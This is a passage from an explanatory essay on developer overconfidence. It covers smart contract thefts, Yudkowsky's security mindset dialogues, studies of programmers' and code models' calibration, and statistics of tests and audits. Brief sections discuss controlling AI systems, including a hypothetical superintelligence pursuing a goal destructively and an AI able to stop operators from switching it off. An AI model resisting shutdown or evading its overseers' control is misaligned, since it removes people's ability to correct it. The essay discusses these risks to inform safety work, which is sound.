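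Coral considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input directly. Long use by honest customers is therefore poor evidence about what a thief could do.

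Most good programmers respond with what Coral calls "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. To protect a file of passwords, they might encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But a thief who can read one hidden file can probably read the other. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can use to check what the user types but cannot turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file then gains much less, and the system no longer depends on nobody being able to read it.

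For Coral, removing assumptions in this way is the deeper half of security mindset. Unlike ordinary paranoia, it protects against attacks that the designer has not thought of. In one of her examples, companies sent emails with the return address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some with bank statements attached. A designer who made sure that replies contained nothing private would not have needed to foresee this.

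The DAO's designers appointed curators to stop a majority from voting itself all the money, and they planned changes against several other voting attacks, but they did not plan for a recipient that called back into the DAO's contract. Tual's claim that an empty dividend account could do no harm resembles the companies' belief about their return address. Some of the eventual repairs removed assumptions. Afri Schoedon proposed a library for Parity's wallets that nobody could claim or kill, so nobody would have had to check who owned it. Balancer's third version gives every calculation an explicit rounding direction, so its developers no longer need to judge whether an error is "minimal".

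The explanation is easy to fit to these cases afterwards, though, because anyone can describe a flaw as a hidden assumption once they know where it is. In three of them, the simpler habits of ordinary paranoia would also have been enough. Slock.it could have searched its code for every call to the faulty function, Parity could have claimed its own library, and Nomad could have sent an unproved message to a copy of its bridge. Balancer is the best evidence for Coral's deeper skill, because its developers had written the dangerous assumption beside the code and someone still broke it later.

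In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods. When she worries that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, the company's leader, Mr Topaz, replies that of course the company will not program them to do that. Coral concludes that he is picturing only how the drones should work, and that someone like him cannot see what he is missing or recognise an adviser who could help. She also says that a team cannot add security at the end, and that a secure version of a new product takes at least 50% or two years longer to build, whichever is less.

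Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, a chance of 0.0005%. The same improvement in the odds would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%. On this view, advice helps teams most when they are already fairly competent.

### Objections to the dialogues

Several readers replied that Yudkowsky had offered little evidence for a special talent that people either have or lack. One had taken a university course in computer security where the exam scores formed a single hump, not the two expected if some students had the talent and others lacked it. This reader thought that security skill was a matter of degree and that most breaches happened because companies lacked even ordinary paranoia. One of the reader's former employers had been attacked because an engineer used the wrong version of a standard command, a mistake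 a code search would have found. A defender of the dialogues agreed that the evidence was thin and said Yudkowsky had wanted to present the idea without arguing for it in detail.

The same critic questioned Coral's odds. Someone who gives odds of 1,000,000 to 1 should be wrong about once in a million such predictions, and nobody has a record like that. By the ordinary standard of calibration, Coral is too confident in judging other people overconfident.

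The critic's main counterexample to the claim that a team without security mindset at the start is doomed was PayPal. Its founders had no idea at first that fraud would be a problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. This is a strong objection, but PayPal could survive its early mistakes because it ran its own software and could change it whenever it learned something. The DAO lost almost a third of its ether within a few hours, and nobody could alter its code. Learning from attacks works when the early ones are small and the developers can respond, as Block.one and CMS could. Nomad could change its code too, but it lost nearly everything within hours of the first theft that mattered.

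### Intention and implementation

Vitalik Buterin had connected smart contracts with AI the year before the dialogues. In his post of 19 June 2016, two days after The DAO theft, he defined every theft or loss from a contract as a difference between what its makers intended and what they implemented. If the two were the same, a "theft" would be a gift. But nobody can write down the whole intention. A rule that nobody may take 10,000 ether from a fund sounds sensible until the fund wants to pay someone 10,000 ether for a service. If the rule allows payments that the fund's members approve, it must distinguish real approval from a manipulated vote.

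Buterin compared this with what AI researchers call the complexity of value. A superintelligent machine told to cure cancer may find that killing everyone is the surest method. If it is forbidden to kill, it may freeze everyone instead. Each new rule closes one gap but leaves others, and a powerful search will find them.

He concluded that no single technology would make contracts safe, and recommended several layers of protection, including waiting periods and proofs of particular properties. A programmer can't prove that a contract is "fair", but can prove, for example, that customers who send tokens will get either the agreed exchange or a refund. Yudkowsky puts less trust in layers. Coral wants one main defence that works, with others behind it, and compares a stack of weak defences to twenty amateur codes that an intern at the US National Security Agency breaks in an afternoon.

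The cases give some support both to adding layers of defense and to getting the main code right. The DAO's waiting period had nothing to do with reentrancy, but it held the stolen ether long enough for Ethereum's community to return it. Balancer's automatic alarm saved most of the money in its newest pools within about 20 minutes. Pause switches that depend on people do worse. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of the projects attacked before May 2022 had such a switch, and only one of them used it within the first hour. As Coral would point out, none of these layers would have been needed if the main code had been right.

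In July 2016 Buterin published a second essay, for blockchain and AI safety researchers. He argued that both groups are trying to control complex, clever systems with simple ones that can't be changed once they exist. In his comparison, AI safety researchers with an IQ of 150 are trying to control machines with an IQ of 6,000, while blockchains use rules with an IQ of 5 to control people with an IQ of 150. He suggested that each field could borrow from the other. For instance, curators who can halt a fund but not spend its money resemble a person who can safely interrupt an AI system. He also recommended having different teams build the same component separately, so that someone would be more likely to notice one team's mistake.

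One reader objected that people don't have to control an AI system with a fixed rule. Another replied that the comparison was between humanity, the "simple" system, and a superintelligence. The objection is still reasonable for today's AI companies, which can rewrite their models' instructions and retrain the models.

### How far the cases bear on AI

Yudkowsky applies his argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. He recalls someone who thought it unlikely that an AGI would improve itself drastically overnight. He replied that a safe design should not depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer approved, so it would not matter whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. He also wants such a system to use only methods its operator has approved, rather than any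 method that nobody has forbidden.

This resembles the smart contract cases because both involve search. A thief searches possible transactions for one that pays, and a capable AI system may search possible actions for one that meets its goal. Either can find a case the designers never considered, and the AI system can do so without hostile intent.

The four contract cases show that skilled programmers can be sure of a system shortly before someone determined to find a flaw breaks it, even with their own money or reputation at risk. That is a good reason to ask AI developers for more than their own confidence. The cases are much weaker evidence of how likely an AI disaster is, because they are all failures and because smart contracts differ from AI models. Nomad's flaw was in a few lines that anyone could read. Developers train an AI model on data, and no programmer writes out the rules it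 ends up following, so its flaws may be harder to find and repair.

An AI model that runs on its maker's computers is easier to withdraw than an immutable contract, and in this respect it is closer to EOS or PayPal. The DAO is a closer comparison when nobody could undo the first serious failure, for example if the maker has let anyone download the model, or if the system could stop its operators from switching it off. The number of blockchain thefts cannot settle whether future AI systems will be able to resist being switched off.

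HealthCare.gov may be more instructive for AI companies than the thefts. It failed without an attacker, and its engineers knew it was in bad shape. Its managers set the launch date without deciding which test results would make them postpone it, and a company that announces a release date for an AI model before making that decision runs the same risk.

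## Experiments on how well programmers judge their own work

Six failures cannot show how wrong developers usually are about their code, but experiments can come closer. Researchers plant flaws in a program, or set a task with a checkable result, and compare how well programmers think they did with how well they did. Because the stakes are small and many participants are students or volunteers, these studies are better evidence about ordinary judgement than about the judgement of people with $150 million at stake.

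### Insecure code that its authors trusted

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues compared five code libraries for encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. They recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub and asked them to imagine an app for volunteers who report on pollution and human trafficking from dangerous places, where someone might seize and hack their devices. The programmers wrote short pieces of code that created keys, encrypted data or checked certificates. Afterwards the researchers showed them each solution again and asked whether they agreed that it was secure.

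In 78 of 396 working solutions, or 20%, the programmer considered the code secure but the researchers found that it was not. Many of the 396 were secure, so programmers misjudged more than 20% of the insecure ones. Checking certificates was the hardest task. Only 22% of those given it produced working code, and none of that code was secure.

Eleven users of the library PyCrypto chose DES, an obsolete cipher that the library's documentation advises against. Nine of them mentioned web posts that contained insecure example code. Code copied from such a post encrypts and decrypts correctly, so a programmer can't tell from running it that it is insecure.

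The 20% figure could be too low or too high for everyday work. The story about dangerous places reminded participants that security mattered, and programmers without a reminder might do worse. But the participants were unpaid and most were using an unfamiliar library, which may have raised the figure. Of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part, only 256 produced usable results, and those who gave up may have had a more modest view of their code. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so there are no probabilities to compare with results.

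### What reviewers miss

Developers often trust code because a colleague has reviewed it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) measured how much such reviews catch. They asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Eighty reviewers received code with an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker enter database commands through an input. The other 66 received code that accepted negative numbers, which users could exploit. The researchers did not mention security beforehand.

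Of the 80 reviewers shown the SQL injection, 52 (65%) reported it, whereas only 14 of the 66 (21%) shown the flaw involving negative numbers noticed it. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, but only SQL injection is a textbook attack.

Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 still did not. Eight of those who missed the vulnerability involving negative numbers said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for it. Slock.it made a similar mistake in 2016, when it found the fault in The DAO's dividend function and looked no further. A few reviewers were too unsure of themselves. Three who reported the SQL injection on the second reading said they had noticed it the first time but doubted it was a real problem.

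Many reviewers had been checking only whether the code worked. In *Less is More*, an experiment with 150 participants, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the flaws. Adding a checklist brought no significant improvement, even one written for the flaws in that code. The eightfold figure may be a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, because in the 2021 study "seven times more likely" described the difference between 65% and 21%. If so, the instruction would raise a reviewer's chance from, say, 20% to 67%.

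Even reviewers who are looking for vulnerabilities miss some. Another group of researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and no developer found all seven.

Smart contract developers also often miss security flaws. In the interview study *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*, 29 developers each spent up to 25 minutes looking for security problems in a contract with two planted flaws. Eight found both, eight found one, and 13 found neither. The ten developers with less than a year's experience found 15% of the flaws on average, and the 19 with more experience found 55%.

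Of the developers whose contract was open to reentrancy, 53% found the flaw, five years after an attacker used it to steal from The DAO. Among those whose contract had a set-up function that anyone could call, 43% noticed it. That kind of mistake had opened Parity's wallets to theft. One developer looked up reentrancy in a widely used reference contract, went back to a contract that had the flaw, and concluded, "I don't see anything major." Twenty-five minutes is short for a review that would take an auditor days, but the developers knew they were looking for flaws, and the contracts were small.

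The interviews help explain why developers release code that nobody has examined closely. Of the 29 interviewed, 83% did not name security as a top priority. Some needed to release quickly, some had copied a popular project, assuming others had checked it, and some expected an audit to catch any problems. The experienced developers tended to rely on the audit as the final check.

People do say that security matters when asked directly. In *Smart contract security*, a survey of 156 smart contract practitioners by Wan, Xia and colleagues (2021), 85% called security important, and respondents estimated that it took up 29% of their development effort. The surveys differ in their questions and participants, but the contrast resembles the one in the review experiments, where many people could find a flaw once reminded to look.

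### Judging one's own tests

Developers also have to decide how to look for faults, and they often choose the method that seems to have worked for them. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024), in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, examined whether people can tell which method that is. They taught 32 final-year computer science students in Madrid three techniques:

- code reading, in which the student works out what the program does from its text;
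- branch testing, in which the student writes tests that make the program take each possible turn at every decision;
- equivalence partitioning, in which the student divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and tests examples from each.

Every student used each technique on a different program of 200 to 240 lines, with up to seven faults planted by the researchers. The students then said which technique had helped them find the most faults. Vegas and colleagues could use 23 of the answers, and 11 of those were wrong. On average, the share of faults these 11 students found was 31 percentage points lower with the technique they named than with their best one. For example, a student might have found 80% of the faults with branch testing and 49% with code reading, but named code reading.

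Vegas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the next year's students, and 19 of 37 were wrong, with an average loss of 25 points. A student who picked one of the three techniques at random would have been wrong up to two thirds of the time. These students therefore did only a little better than chance, and the link between belief and result was too weak to rule out guessing.

The students knew how many faults they had reported, but some of their reports were mistaken or duplicated, and nobody had told them what they had missed. A developer whose tests all pass is in a similar position. The students also tended to think that a technique's success depended on how well they had applied it, and to overlook weaknesses in the technique itself. Someone who thinks this way will respond to a missed fault by applying the same method more carefully, when a different method might be needed. But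 the students had never tested software professionally, and experienced testers may know their own strengths better.

### Ranges that are too narrow

An estimate of "about 40 hours" doesn't show how sure the developer is. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken discuss a more informative format, in which the developer gives a minimum, a maximum and the probability that the true figure lies between them.

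Jørgensen and Teigen asked 12 software professionals to estimate the work needed for 30 maintenance tasks that had already been finished, giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the true figure. They could consult a small database of similar projects. For the first ten tasks, only 64% of their ranges contained the true figure.

Overprecision, or giving too narrow a range for an estimate, is different from optimism. A developer who expects every job to be quick will mostly underestimate the time needed, but a range that is too narrow can miss in either direction. Someone whose estimates are right on average can still be far too sure of each one.

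How researchers ask the question also affects the result. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, people are less overprecise when they say how sure they are of a range than when they produce a range that is 90% certain. The same paper cites an experiment in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. The gap between 90% and 64% may therefore be partly due to how the question was asked. However, anyone releasing a contract that holds a lot of money needs to be at least 90% sure, and people do worst at that level of confidence.

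### Programming with AI assistants

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two trials of how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers who maintain public software projects. The first ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, according to Simon Willison's weblog. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed.

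The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), but they believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). On a job that took an hour without AI, a developer with these average results would have spent about 71 minutes with AI and thought it had taken about 50. The developers could not easily discover their mistake, since nobody did the same task twice.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2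 hours with AI and 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others.

The two trials are therefore poor evidence that AI slows programmers down today, and METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speed-up by early 2026. The first trial is better evidence about self-knowledge. Experienced developers working on code they knew well thought the tool had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The second trial could not measure the real effect reliably, so it cannot show whether their judgement has improved.

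### Do code models know when they are wrong?

AI language models can also express confidence in the code they write, because they assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) they produce. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested whether these probabilities help predict which code will work. When GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, completed a line of code with an average probability above 90%, the result passed its tests only 52% of the time.

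The probability a model assigns to code measures how likely the text is given the model's training data, not whether the code works. A mistake that many programmers make can therefore have a high probability. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, another early model, was well calibrated at predicting the next token, a task much closer to its training.

To judge a model's forecasts, they compared its Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the average success rate:

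Skill score = (Brier score of the constant forecast − actual Brier score) ÷ Brier score of the constant forecast

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who only matches the constant forecast scores 0. The developer who called each of ten releases 95% safe and saw three fail would have a skill score of (0.21 − 0.2725) ÷ 0.21, or about −0.30.

Spiess and colleagues got inconsistent results when they asked models to reflect on code the models had just written. Giving GPT-3.5 a few examples first raised its skill score for code completion from 0 to 0.15, above the 0.05 that the German weather service treats as the minimum for a good forecast. Adjusting the models' probabilities to fit past results also generally helped, but this requires a record of those results.

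GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and current models write working code far more often. This alone would narrow the gap between confidence and results. If a model always reports 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 52% to 90%, it becomes perfectly calibrated, but its skill score is 0 because its confidence is the same for working and broken code. A model's success rate on coding tests is therefore weak evidence of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how well current models do this.

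The 52% can't be compared with the programmers' results either, because Spiess and colleagues tested whether code worked, while Acar and colleagues judged whether working code was secure.

### How large the error is

Overprecision is the most clearly measured of the three errors that Moore and Healy distinguish. At first, the professionals' ranges contained the correct value 26 percentage points less often than their stated confidence implied.

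Overestimation is harder to measure because the direction of the error changes with the task. In *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl asked 104 professional Java developers at companies in Poland and Ukraine to estimate how long nine jobs would take them. The developers greatly overestimated the time for the small jobs. For example, the typical estimate for adding a feature to a coffee machine program was two hours, but the typical time taken was 8 minutes.

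On the four larger jobs, the least skilled quarter of developers gave the lowest estimates on average. They expected to need about 40 hours for a web system that had taken six companies between 29 and 527 hours, with a median of 215. Since the 104 developers never built the larger systems, nobody knows how long the work would have taken them. Still, the results fit Moore and Healy's finding about hard and easy tasks.

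The evidence on overplacement is thin, because none of these experiments asked programmers to rank themselves against colleagues. The closest evidence comes from Jørgensen and colleagues, who asked programmers to rate themselves from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The least skilled quarter gave themselves 3.3 on average and the most skilled 4.0. These ratings differed little, although the groups' results were far apart. On one task, 43% of the least skilled and 95% of the most skilled produced a correct solution. The least skilled also rated their ability to estimate work at 3.1, higher than the two middle quarters rated theirs.

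### Does expertise help?

The smart contract study suggests that expertise makes people better at finding flaws, but there is much less evidence that it makes them better judges of their own work.

Acar and colleagues found that experience with Python made no noticeable difference to whether a programmer's code was secure. A background in security may have helped, although the effect could have been chance. Programmers with that background had an estimated 1.65 times the odds of believing that insecure code was secure, but the uncertainty range is 0.86 to 3.14, so there may be no difference. No other characteristic that the researchers tested predicted this mistake either.

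In the review experiment by Braz and colleagues, programmers who often reviewed code or thought about vulnerabilities while writing it were more likely to find the flaw. Years of professional experience did not predict who would find it. Reviewers therefore seem to benefit more from practising this specific skill than from general seniority. The experts who wrote Parity's code had plenty of experience, but of a related kind.

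Outsiders also have trouble recognising expertise. Jørgensen and colleagues tested how often various indicators identified the more skilled of two developers, where guessing would be right half the time. Developers' ratings of their own programming were right 65% of the time, years of experience 60%, and employers' grades of junior, intermediate or senior 57%. Of the developers graded senior, 26% were in the least skilled quarter.

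None of these experiments compared experts' and novices' estimates of how likely their own code was to survive an attack with the results of attacking it. Specialists in contract security may still be well calibrated about their own contracts.

### Does feedback help?

The 12 professionals who gave 90% confidence ranges learned the true figure after every task. Their ranges contained it 64% of the time in the first ten tasks, 70% in the next ten and 81% in the last ten, so they were still overconfident after 20 rounds of feedback.

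In other, less encouraging studies at Jørgensen's laboratory, developers estimated a programming task and how uncertain that estimate was, did the work and then learned how accurate they had been. Most were overconfident at first and stayed so, despite prompt and repeated feedback. To improve, developers seemed to need to replace intuition with an explicit method for judging uncertainty, such as a rule based on how far off their earlier estimates had been, though even that was not always enough.

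These developers had unusually good feedback, because each task soon gave them a number to compare with their estimate. Feedback about security is much worse. A developer who encrypts an app badly learns of the mistake only if someone breaks in and the break-in becomes known. Balancer's developers learned the result of one rounding decision more than four years later. A developer who releases three contracts a year would need at least a decade to collect thirty results, because a contract provides no result until someone tries to rob it.

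## What tests, audits and time in use can justify

Developers have so few results to learn from that they have to base their confidence on tests that passed, audits that found nothing serious, or years in which nobody lost money. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much confidence each of these supports. It works best for faults that honest users might hit by accident, and much less well for faults that thieves look for.

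### Clean test runs

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of all its uses. A test picked at random from those uses passes with probability 1 − p, so n such tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n tests pass, 3/n is therefore the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

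After 300 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 1%. To claim fewer than one failure in a million uses, a developer needs 3 million clean tests. These estimates use an approximation that is good above about 30 tests. After ten clean releases, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 26%, so a team with that record can rule out only rates higher than that.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which by the rule put its failure rate below 3/200, or 1.5%. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more random tests on every program. The worst one failed 9,656, just under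 1%, so the limit held for all 27. A program with that failure rate had a 14% chance of passing the first 200 tests.

The students underestimated how reliable their programs were. The median estimate among the 21 who gave one was 95%, but every program was right on more than 99% of the tests. They were estimating how often their programs would fail on ordinary inputs, not whether someone could break them.

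The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use. A thousand tests of small deposits give no limit on how often large withdrawals fail. The code must also stay the same. Littlewood and Wright, of City University in London, point out that when a test of safety-critical software reveals a fault, the developers must repair it and then complete a new run of tests without failures. Nomad changed its bridge's code after an audit, so honest transfers made before the change were no evidence about the new check.

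Someone must also notice each failure. Knight and Leveson could do this because they had a trusted 28th program to compare answers with, but developers often have no trusted answers to check against.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding up several limits gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose a service uses five contracts, each with 1,000 clean tests. Each contract's failure rate has an upper limit of 0.3%, so the limits add up to 1.5%. But the chance that all 5,000 tests pass depends only on the sum of the five failure rates, and it falls to 5% when that sum reaches 0.3%, so the limit for the whole service is also 0.3%.

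### Years without a failure

Time in use follows the same logic, with hours in place of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record is worth to someone who knows nothing else about the program. Such a person starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. Each clean hour then counts against the high rates more than the low ones. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives a short formula, where t₀ is the clean time so far and t is the further time that matters:

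Chance of no failure during a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. After four clean years, roughly what Balancer's second version had before the theft, the chance of a clean fifth year is 80%. Littlewood and Strigini were thinking of aircraft, where regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Observation alone would take a billion clean hours, about 114,000 years, to give a 50% chance of another billion.

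The formula assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, and that the program and the way people use it stay the same. It also assumes that nothing is known beforehand, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves call rather unrealistic. Most people know something about similar programs, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using that knowledge openly because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

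Suppose an investor believes that contracts of a certain kind lose money to a flaw about once in 25 years. One simple way to include this belief is to add 25 years to the clean time in the formula. For a new contract, the chance of a clean year is then 25 ÷ 26, or 96.2%. After four clean years it is 29 ÷ 30, or 96.7%. The record added half a percentage point. The rest comes from the assumed 25 years, so the investor should check that assumption.

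Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a harder target. They asked what someone must believe beforehand to give a program even odds of running for a million hours after testing it for only 1,000. In their example, the person must already have put the chance at 46%, so the test adds four percentage points.

A developer's or auditor's reputation is also a record of past results. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten clean releases, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The formula applies only if the next job resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a good measure of how alike two pieces of software are. Parity's wallets, for example, were too different from its client for the client's record to apply to them.

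Fixing faults as they appear makes software more reliable, but the gains diminish. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. It had grown less than fourfold, while the testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures get repaired early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also add faults, and only a new period without failures gives evidence that a particular repair did not.

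### What another audit adds

If three reviewers work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw, all three miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%. A fourth such reviewer would lower this to 2.6%.

Independence here means that one reviewer's failure to see a flaw does not change the chance that the next will see it. Even reviewers who work separately are unlikely to be independent in this sense, because some flaws are hard for everybody to see. In the review experiment by Braz and colleagues, for example, far fewer reviewers found the less familiar flaw than the textbook one.

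Suppose instead that two thirds of flaws are easy, and a reviewer finds 85% of them, while one third are hard, and a reviewer finds 10%. The average is still 60%, so a single audit looks exactly as good as before. Several audits together look much worse:

| Number of audits | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, if some flaws are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
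| 2 | 16% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| 11 | 0.004% | 10.5% |

If each audit independently had a 60% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw would get past all eleven of Balancer's audits about once in 24,000 times. Counting only the three relevant audits raises the chance to 6.4%, and shared blind spots could raise it to about a quarter. The 60% is invented, so none of these figures is an estimate of Balancer's real risk.

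Suppose one contract in ten has a flaw, before any audit, that would let a thief empty it. After three clean audits, the chance that a contract has such a flaw is about 0.7% if the auditors were independent, and 2.7% if they shared blind spots as in the table. If the contract holds $100 million and a thief would eventually find any such flaw, the expected loss is about $0.7 million in the first case and $2.7 million in the second.

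Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions and taking a majority vote, hoping that they would rarely fail together. If the 27 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

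About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the programs that failed together came from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees but not both. Nobody had copied these mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain the pattern by the difficulty of the inputs. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

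The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for every kind of program. Supporters of the voting method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Applying the result to audits is an inference, because the students were writing programs and auditors read them. The inference is fairly safe, since an auditor who believes that cosines are accurate enough has no reason to object to code that uses them.

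Extra reviewers still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using separate versions improves reliability to some extent over using a single one. In the table, the second audit still removes more than a quarter of the remaining risk, and the third removes about a seventh. A third firm that works differently from the first two may help more than one that works the same way. Language models have now made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with them again. Versions from the same model probably share more mistakes than the versions by 27 students did.

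### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Two reviews of the same code also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that this reviewer catches about half of all flaws. If 15 is half, there are 30 altogether:

Estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

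If one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 flaws appear on both lists, they have found 25 different flaws. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about 5 remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is unreliable when the numbers are small. If the lists had shared 8 flaws, the estimated total would be about 37, with about 10 unseen. If they had shared 12, the total would be 25, with 2 unseen. The overlap can easily change by that much depending on which differently worded findings are counted as the same flaw.

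Hard flaws cause a worse and more dangerous error, because they make the formula underestimate the total. Suppose there are 30 real flaws, 20 easy and 10 hard, with the same 85% and 10% chances as before. Each reviewer finds about 18, nearly all of them easy, and the lists share between 14 and 15. The formula gives a total of about 22, and the reviewers have found between 21 and 22, so they would conclude that at most one flaw remains when there are more than eight. A large overlap may mean that the reviewers have found nearly everything, or only that they are good at finding the same kinds of flaws.

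If one auditor concentrates on arithmetic and the other on who may call which function, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will instead greatly overestimate the number of unseen flaws. It is therefore most useful when both have reviewed all of the code. An estimate of five unseen flaws is a good reason to delay a launch, but an estimate of zero is a poor reason to go ahead, especially because the count gives a misleading comment the same weight as a flaw that lets someone empty the contract.

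### Why attackers break these sums

The calculations for tests and time in use assume that failures happen by chance, but a thief can deliberately construct an input that causes one, as Coral argues in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Honest users of Nomad's bridge had no reason to send a message without first proving it. After ten million honest transfers without a failure, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3 in 10 million, yet anyone who sent an unproved message on purpose was certain to succeed.

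Security against theft depends on whether a usable flaw exists, however rarely ordinary use triggers it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly separate the chance that software has no faults from the rate at which it fails. They argue that good engineering practice is evidence about the chance of having no faults, and that it is a mistake to convert it into a claim of some small failure rate. They still stood by their main conclusion, but wrote that faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the testing equipment could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

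The reward for an attack also grows with the funds at stake, so the failure rate is not constant, as the formula for time in use requires. Suppose a contract held $1 million for three years without a failure and now holds $100 million. Counting only time, the formula gives a 75% chance (3 ÷ 4) of a clean fourth year. If thieves' efforts rise in proportion to the money, exposure should be measured in dollar-years instead. The first three years then count as 3 million and the fourth as 100 million, so the chance is 3 ÷ 103, or about 3%. Nobody knows whether effort does rise in proportion, and both figures are too pessimistic for most contracts because they assume no prior knowledge of the failure rate. But a clean record set with little money at stake is much weaker evidence than its length suggests. A thief who finds a flaw early also has a reason to wait for more deposits.

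Attackers' methods also improve, which can make unchanged code unsafe. Tornado Cash is a privacy service that runs as contracts on Ethereum. Users deposit ether and later withdraw it to a different address by presenting a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made a deposit without revealing which one. The system is safe only if nobody can forge such a proof, and that depends on BN254, an elliptic curve used in cryptography.

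Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits, where n bits means that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. The curve BN254 was once considered 128-bit. After researchers improved a method of attack, Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an audit of another project, put the curve at about 102 bits, making an attack about 67 million times easier than at 128. The paper noted that the cryptocurrency Zcash had changed curves for this reason. Even at 102 bits, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need some 160,000 years. Zellic reasonably wrote that the proofs were not directly at risk, though further research might weaken the curve again.

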